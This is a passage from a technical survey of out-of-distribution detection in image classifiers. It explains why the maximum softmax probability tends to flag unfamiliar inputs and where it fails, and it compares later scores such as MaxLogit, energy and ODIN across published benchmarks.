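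In another experiment, researchers searched for the images that a digit classifier labels with the highest confidence. They reduced MNIST images to 9 × 9 pixels, each black or white, which allows $2^{81}$ possible images. They drew $2^{27}$ of these at random, about 134 million (the paper rounds this to 100 million), and kept the five images with the highest confidence for each digit. These images were noisy, but all contained shapes reminiscent of the digits.

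Unlike the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues, these came from a search that wasn't steered towards high confidence, and the highest-scoring images partly resembled the training data. However, the resemblance is a visual judgement, and 134 million images are a tiny fraction of the $2^{81}$ possible ones. The experiment also doesn't show how confident the classifier was on most of the random images.

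Under the filtering account, the two-coordinate example is misleading because an input of only two numbers has no features to extract and nothing to filter out. The obvious way to create an outlier is to multiply a training example by a large number, which in common networks also lengthens the feature vector. A large enough multiplier can push the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Unfamiliar photographs can't differ from familiar ones in this way because pixel brightness has a maximum.

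### One formula for both effects

To put length and direction together, Pearce and colleagues simplify the softmax with two assumptions. They assume that the weights have the even arrangement, and that every cosine except the largest equals $-1/(K-1)$, as it would for a training example that points exactly along its own class's weight vector. Write $L$ for the length of the feature vector and $m$ for the largest cosine. If the weight vectors have length 1, the softmax becomes

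$$\mathrm{MSP} \approx \frac{e^{Lm}}{e^{Lm} + (K-1)\,e^{-L/(K-1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-L\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + m\right)}}.$$

Pearce and colleagues interpret $L$ as the strength of the distinguishing features in the input and $m$ as the familiarity of their combination. The approximate MSP rises with both. A different weight length would change the values but not the ranking of inputs, and only the ranking matters for OOD detection.

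The second assumption can't be exactly true for most inputs. Evenly spread weight vectors add up to zero, so their cosines with any feature vector must also add up to zero. With 10 classes, if the largest cosine is 0.5, the other nine must sum to −0.5, but the assumption makes them sum to −1. The table shows how much this matters for 10 classes. The last column divides the required sum equally among the other nine classes, which gives the highest MSP possible for that length and largest cosine.

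| Length $L$ | Largest cosine $m$ | MSP, simplified formula | MSP, other cosines equal and summing to $-m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

A long, familiar-looking feature vector gets almost full confidence. Halving its length or lowering its largest cosine to 0.5 leaves the MSP at 0.95 or more, but doing both lowers it to 0.70. Length and cosine are multiplied in the exponent, so moderate reductions in both can have a large combined effect. This may be why the MSP often separates familiar from unfamiliar images even though neither length nor cosine alone separates them cleanly.

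The formula always overstates the MSP when $m$ is below 1, and the error is greater for less familiar inputs. It is best understood as a summary of the mechanism, and Pearce and colleagues present it as one that trades accuracy for readability.

### Why unfamiliar inputs still get through

If unfamiliar inputs always landed in the low-confidence region, the AUROC would be 100%. Pearce and colleagues estimated how much of the shortfall comes from each of several causes:

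- **Saturation.** The MSP can be so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1 for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, and then it can't rank them.
- **Extrapolation.** An unfamiliar input can land beyond the training clusters, even further from the boundary, where confidence is higher still.
- **Class ambiguity.** Some training images really do resemble two classes, and the network correctly learns to give them low confidence. An unfamiliar input then has to score lower than those images to stand out. This is label uncertainty, which the MSP can't distinguish from unfamiliarity.
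- **Feature overlap.** A familiar and an unfamiliar input can get the same feature vector. No score computed from that vector can tell them apart.

Feature overlap is easy to produce. When the researchers trained a network on three types of clothing, including ankle boots, it consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence. The digits' features lay among those of the boots rather than in a remote part of the feature space.

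To measure the causes of the drop in confidence, the researchers compared several scores on the same networks. One was the entropy of the softmax output, which is higher when the probability is spread over more classes. To correct for saturation, they also computed the entropy after dividing the logits by 10. They then estimated the density of the training feature vectors by fitting a mixture of Gaussians with as many components as there were classes. This estimator can flag inputs far from the training clusters, even when the classifier's confidence isn't low.

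Any improvement from replacing entropy with density as the score is attributed to extrapolation or class ambiguity. This comparison can't separate the two, because ambiguous training images narrow the band in which the softmax can flag inputs, so more unfamiliar inputs fall outside it. Whatever the density estimator still misses is attributed to feature overlap.

The researchers trained ResNet18 on each of five datasets and tested it against the other four. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The table gives AUROCs and the estimated shortfalls in percentage points.

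| Training data | MSP | Entropy | Density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 87.7% | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

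Saturation made no difference here. The original table has two errors. It lists the CIFAR-10 overlap as 0.7, but the correct value is 10.7 (100 minus 89.3), which is also the value needed to get the average of 7.4. Its caption also gives saturation as the main cause in standard training, but according to the figures and the main text, most of the shortfall comes from feature overlap.

The main cause of the shortfall varies by dataset, which the averages don't show. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, extrapolation and ambiguity account for most of it, consistent with the usual criticism of the softmax. For the three datasets of colour photographs, feature overlap is the larger cause, and for CIFAR-100 it accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. A better score computed from the same feature vectors could therefore help a lot on Fashion-MNIST but very little on CIFAR-100.

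The split also depends heavily on the density estimator. If the mixture of Gaussians fits the training features badly, the method counts the mixture's mistakes as overlap. The researchers tried to avoid this with extensive tuning, and they found that another common type of density estimator did worse. But they tuned the settings to maximise the AUROC for OOD detection, which requires examples of unfamiliar data. That makes the density estimator look better than it would if the unfamiliar inputs weren't known in advance, and it may inflate the share they assign to extrapolation and ambiguity. The 7.4 points are an estimate of what this estimator couldn't detect, and some of those inputs may have had distinct feature vectors.

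Class ambiguity can matter much more than it did on these datasets. In an experiment that Pearce and colleagues discuss, Mukhoti and colleagues added artificial digits to MNIST that fell between two classes and had conflicting labels. The softmax then had an AUROC of 84% against clothing images, compared with about 94% for ordinary digits in Pearce and colleagues' own tests. The comparison is loose because the networks differed, but the mechanism predicts a lower score when much of the training data is ambiguous and so warrants low confidence.

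### Pretrained networks

If feature overlap comes from discarding too much information, a network with more varied features should have less overlap. One way to get such features is pretraining. Developers first train a network on a large, general dataset, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on the smaller dataset of interest.

Pearce and colleagues repeated their measurements with an EfficientNetB1 pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it separately on satellite images, bowel cancer tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves, and tested each version against the other four datasets. The MSP averaged an AUROC of 99.0%, ranging from 96.8% for bean leaves to 100.0% for pets. The density estimator reached 99.9% or 100.0% on every dataset, so almost no feature overlap remained. Saturation now measurably lowered the AUROC, but only by 0.3 points on average.

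A plausible explanation is that training on ImageNet had already given the network features for fur, petals and many other things, so it can represent a flower as a flower rather than as a weak or strange bean leaf. This remains a conjecture, because the researchers measured the overlap but not which features removed it.

The comparison with the ResNet18 results exaggerates the effect of pretraining, because the networks and datasets also differ. Telling a cat from a satellite image may be easier than telling CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones. Earlier work by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, which Pearce and colleagues include in their survey, provides a closer comparison. For separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, pretraining raised the softmax's AUROC from 91.8% to 95.7%, closing about half of the gap to 100%.

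### Missing familiar features or new ones

The closely related *familiarity hypothesis* holds that a deep classifier detects new classes mainly by the absence of familiar features, and only to a small extent by the presence of new ones. A photograph of an unknown animal gets a low score because it lacks much of what makes a dog, a cat or a horse recognisable. Stripes or horns that appear in none of the known classes contribute little to the low score, because the network never learned to respond to them.

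The filtering account of Pearce and colleagues has much in common with the familiarity hypothesis. Missing features shorten the feature vector, and a shorter vector lowers the MSP. But their account also covers familiar features in unfamiliar combinations, which change the vector's direction without necessarily shortening it. The familiarity hypothesis originally concerned the largest logit, which falls when its supporting features are missing. The MSP falls only if the gaps between logits also shrink. They usually do when the weights are evenly spread, because the logits then add up to zero and the largest can fall only if the average of the others rises.

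If a classifier mostly detects missing features, some of its mistakes are predictable. A dog half hidden behind a fence may get a low score, even though dogs are a known class, because the fence covers features the network relies on. A photograph of a dog next to an unknown animal may get a high score, because the dog supplies all the familiar features and the MSP doesn't measure whether anything else is in the picture.

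*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) addresses another predictable mistake. If an anomaly consists entirely of new features that the network doesn't encode, and the familiar features are still present, any method that relies on familiar features will consistently miss it. The paper proposes measuring how much of an observation the familiar features leave unexplained, and reports fewer missed anomalies. The abnormality module that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on reconstruction errors was an early version of this idea, since the parts of an input that the classifier's features fail to reproduce may be the new ones.

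New features sometimes reach the last layer. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training gives small last-layer weights to features that don't help tell the known classes apart, and that these weights suppress information that could have helped separate known classes from unknown ones. It calls this the attenuation hypothesis. Its detection method compares the features before and after the weights are applied. Removing either set of features made detection worse, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. In terms of the decomposition, a feature vector can have components that hardly affect the logits, and the MSP can't use them.

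*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes that resemble a known one so closely that the classifier assigns them to it with high confidence. An unknown breed of dog has nearly all the features of a known breed, in nearly the same combination, so its feature vector is long and points in a familiar direction. Confidence therefore doesn't fall as it does for a picture of a shirt.

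### Are unfamiliar feature vectors always shorter?

Several later papers have studied the length of the feature vector on its own, usually calling it the *feature norm*. Training should increase this length because, when the network already classifies a training image correctly, a longer feature vector in the same direction gives the correct class more probability and so lowers the loss. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites this pressure as the reason unseen images tend to have shorter feature vectors. The network can lengthen the vectors by responding more strongly to patterns in the training images. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of those patterns, so their vectors lengthen less.

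The first step of that argument follows from the softmax formula. The second is an assumption about how the network produces the longer vectors, and the formula does not guarantee it. According to the same paper, images made to fool a network can also produce strong activations. The paper's proposed detector measures the length of the activations in the block of layers that best separates training images from distorted versions of them.

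*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) found that familiar inputs still have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones when training shortens the vectors overall, for example through weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The pressure to lengthen vectors therefore can't be the whole explanation. Detection depends on this difference, whatever the average length. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) observes that longer feature vectors go together with larger logits and higher class probabilities, as the decomposition implies.

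However, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that natural images from outside ImageNet's classes, such as those in the NINCO test collection, tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. Detectors that use length alone assume the opposite, and the paper suggests that they may need special training to work.

Algebraically, shortening a given feature vector lowers the MSP, but the observation that unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors comes from particular networks and datasets. Where their vectors are longer than those of familiar inputs, the extra length raises the MSP, so a lower score can come only from a direction that favours one class less clearly.

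## When does the score fail in classifiers, and do later scores fix it?

Nothing in the formula for maximum softmax probability (MSP) guarantees that an unfamiliar input will score lower than a familiar one. An ideal detector would rank inputs by how likely they are to be foreign. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is foreign, Bayes' rule gives that probability:

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \, P_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi \, P_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, P_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

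This probability rises with the ratio $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$ from the optimal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues, and the MSP contains neither density.

Knowing the training density alone wouldn't be enough either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with single numbers in place of images. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally typical, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 86%. A very bad model, with its curve centred far below zero, rates lower numbers as more typical. Its AUROC is 92%, the best any score can achieve here.

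A detector built on the MSP therefore relies on side effects of training, and these can fail.

### Inputs far outside the normal range

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that one kind of failure is almost unavoidable. A ReLU network consists of neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually stays within one region, where

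$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k.$$

Here $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and the constant for class $k$ in that region. The gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$. By the theorem, if no two classes have the same weights in any region, then for almost every $x$ the MSP approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

Suppose there are two classes, the constants are zero, and the logits for $x$ differ by 0.5, so the MSP is 0.62. Multiplying the input by 10 raises the difference to 5 and the MSP to 0.993, and multiplying it by 20 raises the MSP to 0.99995.

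The limit on pixel brightness keeps photographs far from this extreme. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the brightest pixel is at 0.8, the image can be multiplied by at most 1.25, which raises the MSP in this example only to 0.65. The theorem matters more for unbounded inputs, such as a weight entered in grams instead of kilograms. For images, the theorem rules out a general guarantee but can't be used to predict how an ordinary unfamiliar photograph will score.

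### Label uncertainty is not unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues object that the MSP measures label uncertainty, whereas a detector needs to measure doubt about whether the input belongs to any known class. This objection applies to ordinary photographs too. A detector that uses the MSP can flag a familiar but ambiguous input and miss an unfamiliar input that clearly resembles one known class.

To test the first case, they used ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one correct label. A photograph of a desk, for example, may show a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, all ImageNet classes. These photographs come from the training distribution, yet the classifiers' predictions were much less certain for them than for other ImageNet images. The scores computed from the logits separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

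For the second case, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. The network classified the dogs as trucks, with confidence values that almost entirely overlapped those for real trucks. Training on only two classes of tiny photographs is an extreme case, but larger classifiers failed in similar ways. Networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes did no better than chance at flagging close-up images of striped patterns.

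They then measured how common such failures are, using 14 ImageNet classifiers and three collections of unfamiliar images: new object classes, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet images, the MSP also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. For the new object classes, this rate ranged from 83% for a ResNet-18 to 56% for the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

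The same paper reports a similar test on text, using BART, a language model trained to classify whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, the MSP accepted 95.6% of pairs from SNLI (a dataset built from image captions), which is no better than chance. It accepted 82.6% of pairs from QNLI (built from questions and Wikipedia text) according to the results table, although the paper's prose gives a higher figure. The SNLI result is weaker evidence of a defect than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels. Only the inputs change (a covariate shift), so high confidence is reasonable when the model still labels the pairs correctly.

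An unfamiliar object in an image can raise a classifier's confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations. They then tested the networks on 478 images that contained a ruler or an annotation, and on copies with it edited out. For some images, the classifier was more confident on the original than on the edited copy. Overall, the MSP had an AUROC of 49% to 56% for detecting the images with a ruler or annotation, which is close to chance.

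Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that a ruler may resemble patterns the network learned to associate with a diagnosis. They also mention the theorem about ReLU networks, but that seems a less likely cause, since a ruler doesn't put any pixel value outside the normal range.

### Larger models, ensembles and training on outliers

One response is to improve the classifier and keep the score. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models and found that the MSP's AUROC generally rose with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, models with similar accuracy differed more in detection performance, and pretraining data became important. Some of the best results came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the test classes treated as new. These models had therefore seen those classes in pretraining, even though the final label set left them out.

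To estimate how well any score could do, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar feature vectors, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector would have. Even with the largest model, this classifier's AUROC for new object classes was more than 5 points below 100%. They call the shortfall irreducible and attribute it to feature overlap. A nonlinear detector might do better on the same features, so the figure is an estimate rather than a proven limit. But the existing scores did worse than the linear classifier, so the features contained information that those scores did not use.

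A second response is to average the predictions of several networks. A *deep ensemble* is a set of copies of a network trained from different random starting points. If one copy gives a photograph 90% cat and 10% dog, and another gives it 10% cat and 90% dog, the average is 50% each, so the ensemble's MSP is 0.5 even though each copy's is 0.9. Disagreement between the copies reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having limited data.

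Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about the label. If all the copies of the classifier label an aeroplane as a cat, averaging their predictions doesn't help. More training data also makes the copies agree more, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. With unlimited familiar data, no epistemic uncertainty would be left for detecting those inputs.

They tested this argument by applying a Laplace approximation to only the last layer of a three-class network. This method estimates a range of plausible weights around the trained ones. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single network. This supports the argument about data but doesn't test deep ensembles, whose copies can also learn different features. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested deep ensembles on their medical images, and the AUROC of the MSP rose by less than one point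 in each of four settings.

*Outlier exposure* changes the training itself. Alongside the familiar images, the network trains on a collection of unfamiliar ones, with an equal probability for every class as the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ is the uniform distribution over the classes, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The second term explicitly trains the network to lower its MSP on unfamiliar inputs.

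Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, with images from other classes as the outliers. Detection improved on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. However, accuracy on images of the known classes altered by, for example, noise or blur fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. A network that learns to be unsure about a wide range of unusual images may also become unsure about ones it could have labelled correctly.

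Adding an extra "none of these" class has a similar limitation. In one experiment, a network learned the classes "keyboard" and "porcupine", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Both methods can work well if developers know roughly what unfamiliar inputs to expect.

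### Training data from a single domain

Most benchmarks use varied training sets such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but many practical classifiers learn from one kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained on 11 such datasets often failed to flag images of an entirely different kind.

The explanation extends the filtering account. All slides of colon tissue share the same colouring and texture, so these features don't help the network tell tissue types apart, and training doesn't push the network to keep them. The network may then respond only to the patterns that separate tissue types, even when those patterns occur in other kinds of images. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, a representation that keeps only the information needed to predict the labels contains no information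 about the domain.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on some of the tissue types in the colon dataset. This paper and its 2026 successor use the reverse convention for FPR95, so the figures are the percentage of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from those of the training classes. The last column adds a filter based on a separate pretrained network.

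| Unfamiliar images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance | Pretrained filter plus nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 38.2% | 27.7% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.8% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Average over eight collections | 53.0% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Held-out types of colon tissue | 59.1% | 40.8% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives 53% for handwritten digits, but the tables show that this is the average over all eight collections. To catch 95% of the texture images with the MSP, a user would have to reject almost every slide.

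Mahalanobis distance couldn't work as well as it does unless the features contained some information about the domain. These results therefore don't show the complete collapse that the theorem describes, but the MSP doesn't use the information that remains.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, offer an explanation for this. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the training features varied in only about as many directions as there were classes, out of 2,048 available. The last layer responds mainly to those directions. Unfamiliar images usually had more activity than familiar ones in the remaining directions, but that activity barely changes the logits, so any score computed from them will miss it. In their tests on images from other domains, the average FPR95 was 51.3% for the MSP and 52.7% for energy, one of its proposed replacements.

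The group also trained the network to predict features from a more general pretrained model, after removing the information about the classes. This lowered the MSP's FPR95 to 42.2% on other domains, and from 73.0% to 66.7% on held-out classes from the same domain. Detecting held-out classes remains difficult for every score in the study. Both papers come from the same group and use overlapping datasets, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

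### Probability split among similar classes

The MSP can also be low because several classes are similar. ImageNet, for example, has more than a hundred dog breeds. A clear photograph of a dog may strongly activate the features that all breeds share without showing which breed it is. The logits of several breeds are then high, and the softmax divides the probability among them.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes. For a photograph of a dog, it assigns a logit of 10 to each of three breeds and 0 to the other seven classes. For a photograph of an unfamiliar object that weakly resembles one class, it assigns a logit of 5 to that class and 0 to the other nine. The table compares the MSP with three later scores. All four should be higher for the familiar input.

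| Input | MSP | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp | MSP at temperature 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: 10, 10, 10, then seven zeros | 0.33 | 10 | 11.10 | 0.10070 |
| Unfamiliar object: 5, then nine zeros | 0.94 | 5 | 5.06 | 0.10045 |

The MSP is much higher for the unfamiliar object than for the dog, while the other scores rank the two correctly. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and in this example that level is the evidence that the first photograph shows a dog of some kind.

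### MaxLogit, energy and ODIN

Taking the logarithm of the MSP shows how these scores are related. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit, then

$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = \log \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the MSP doesn't change how inputs rank, so the MSP gives the same ranking as the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare the three basic scores.

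*MaxLogit* keeps the first term and drops the second. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), partly to address the problem with similar classes. An input with strong features of a known class gets a high score even if several other classes share those features.

The *energy score*, which Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps the second term and reverses its sign. Rearranging the formula gives

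$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j} = z_{\max} - \log \mathrm{MSP}.$$

The MSP is at least $1/K$, so the energy score is at most $\log K$ above the largest logit (2.3 for ten classes, 6.9 for a thousand). If two inputs have the same largest logit, the more ambiguous one has a lower MSP, the same MaxLogit score, and a slightly higher energy score.

The theoretical case for energy is that the log-sum-exp of the logits can be read as the log density of the input, up to a constant. Ray and Srivastava (2026) repeat this claim in the literature review of *VOLTA*. If $e^{z_k}$ is an unnormalised joint density of the input and class $k$, then summing over the classes gives an unnormalised density of the input. But ordinary training doesn't enforce this reading, because the loss depends only on the softmax output, which stays the same when a constant is added to every logit. Even an accurate density would not be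 enough for an ideal detector, which needs the ratio of the input's in-distribution density to its out-of-distribution density.

In practice, evenly spread weights and small biases keep the sum of the logits near zero, so the network can't raise them all together. This may be why MaxLogit and energy work even though the loss doesn't directly control what they measure.

*ODIN*, from Liang, Li and Srikant's *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), keeps the MSP but computes it differently. It has three steps:

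1. Divide the logits by a large temperature $T$, often 1,000, and compute the MSP.
2. Change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this MSP: $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \log \mathrm{MSP}_T(x))$.
3. Compute the MSP of the changed image at the same temperature, and use it as the score.

The second step helps if the change raises the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones. The effect of the temperature follows from a simple approximation. When $T$ is large, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$, so

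$$\mathrm{MSP}_T \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. At a high temperature, the score therefore ranks inputs by how far the largest logit is above the average, rather than above its closest rivals. For the dog this difference is 7, and for the unfamiliar object it is 4.5. If the logits add up to zero, the average is zero and the ranking is the same as MaxLogit's. The first step of ODIN and MaxLogit are thus closely related, though one looks like a correction of the softmax and the other like a way to avoid it.

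### Do the later scores detect new classes better?

Early results favoured the new scores, but later comparisons are less clear. According to Ray and Srivastava's review, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that MaxLogit consistently beat the MSP in large-scale tests.

Shijo and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers on six collections of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 82.1% for the MSP, 81.9% for MaxLogit and 80.7% for energy. MaxLogit was well ahead on one network, MobileNetV3, with 83.2% against 77.6%, but the MSP was ahead on the other five. MaxLogit had the best average FPR95, where lower is better, at 54.5%, followed by energy at 56.4% and the MSP at 58.3%. A user who needs to accept 95% of ordinary inputs would therefore choose MaxLogit, despite the MSP's higher average AUROC.

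Some of the more elaborate scores did better in the same test. ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data, reached an AUROC of 86.7%. Shijo and colleagues' score, which adds selected lower-ranked logits to the largest one, reached 86.9%. Gains like these could come from detecting new classes or from detecting that the images look different.

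Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to answer this. They took images from ImageNet-21K, which shares its sources and collection process with the 1,000-class training set, to keep differences in style small. They removed the 1,000 known classes and any broader or narrower versions of them. They also removed everything under "organism", because the category tree handles living things inconsistently. The dataset therefore doesn't test whether a classifier can recognise an unknown species. After 26 hours of manual selection and checking, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

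The comparison covers nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. Max-Cosine is the largest cosine between the feature vector and a class's weight vector, and ASH-B removes or simplifies activations before computing the logits. For error detection, every ImageNet-OOD image counts as an error. OpenImage-O, the other collection of new classes in the table, comes from a different source and may also differ in style.

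| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors, ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |

ASH-B beat the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but no score beat it by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. This suggests that much of the apparent progress came from detecting differences in style, though the two datasets also contain different classes.

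Other tests by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky support the same conclusion. When they compared sketches of known classes with photographs of new ones, every score tended to rate the sketches as less familiar. MSP came closest to 50%, the level of chance, with an AUROC of 46.4%, compared with 41.0% for MaxLogit and 31.8% for ViM. The original photograph of the zoomed ostrich ranked above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images on every score they tried. After the zoom, it still ranked above 95% of them on MSP, but above only 84% on energy and 62% on ViM.

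They also ran several detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing that would make one image more familiar than another, so the AUROC should be 50%. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD images. But the detectors scored blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, so simple image statistics can influence these scores even without training.

The best score also depends on the network. In Li and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50, replacing the MSP with MaxLogit lowered the FPR95 on textures from 66% to 54% but raised it on ImageNet-OOD from 77% to 80%. With their largest pretrained transformer, MaxLogit lowered the FPR95 on both datasets, from 56% to 45% on ImageNet-OOD. The near-tie in the table comes from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and may not hold for newer models.

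*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides shared code and datasets for comparing these methods, and it also found no method that was best on every dataset. Its standard training sets are varied collections such as CIFAR and ImageNet, as the work on single domains points out, so a method's high rank in the benchmark is weak evidence that it will work well on a classifier for tissue slides.

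### Which score is better at detecting errors?

The MSP has performed much better at error detection. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should test confidence scores meant to prevent mistakes on mistakes from every source, including ordinary errors, errors under covariate shift, and inputs from new classes. In their comparison, the plain MSP was the best method overall. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with ImageNet-OOD, where the MSP had the highest AUROC for detecting errors in every setting they tried, including corrupted images and sketches.

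The dog example shows how a score can be better at one task and worse at the other. The photograph with three equal logits is familiar, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs should accept it. But if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it has at most about a one-in-three chance of naming the right breed, so an error detector should flag it. The low MSP of 0.33 correctly signals a likely error but wrongly marks the photograph as unfamiliar. MaxLogit accepts the photograph as familiar but misses the likely error, because it ignores how close the rival classes are.

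Yang and colleagues found that MaxLogit and the MSP ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, but MaxLogit gave a higher rank to ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. This raised its AUROC for new classes, since those photographs count as familiar, but lowered its AUROC for errors. The improvement on new classes came from accepting more wrong answers, which a user trying to prevent failures would not want.

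Anthony and Kamnitsas's results on medical images show the same trade-off with a different score. Mahalanobis distance detected the rulers and annotations with an AUROC of 73% to 77%, far better than the MSP. But the MSP was better at detecting wrong diagnoses in all four combinations of dataset and network, with an AUROC of 62% to 66%, compared with 52% to 62% for Mahalanobis distance.

However, AUROC for errors also counts a correct prediction as a success when it depends on a coincidence that may not hold in another hospital. For some of the images that passed the MSP filter, the classifier's diagnosis was right only because of the ruler or annotation. When the researchers edited it out, the classifier got the image wrong.

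On this evidence, the MSP is the better default for catching wrong labels. MaxLogit or energy may be better for detecting new classes when many known classes are similar, but this depends on the network, and they can do worse. Scores based on features are better for detecting a change in the kind of image, especially if the classifier was trained on a single domain. ODIN is harder to recommend as a default because it needs extra computation and its settings must be chosen. In the medical study, its AUROC for rulers in skin photographs reached 65% on one network and 52% on the other, even with settings chosen using the unfamiliar images themselves.

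### Is the approach misconceived?

Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier's features or logits to detect unfamiliar inputs is "fundamentally flawed", and that no minor change to the score will fix it. They are right that detection isn't guaranteed to work, and any overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs limits every score computed from those features. The small differences between scores on ImageNet-OOD are consistent with this limit.

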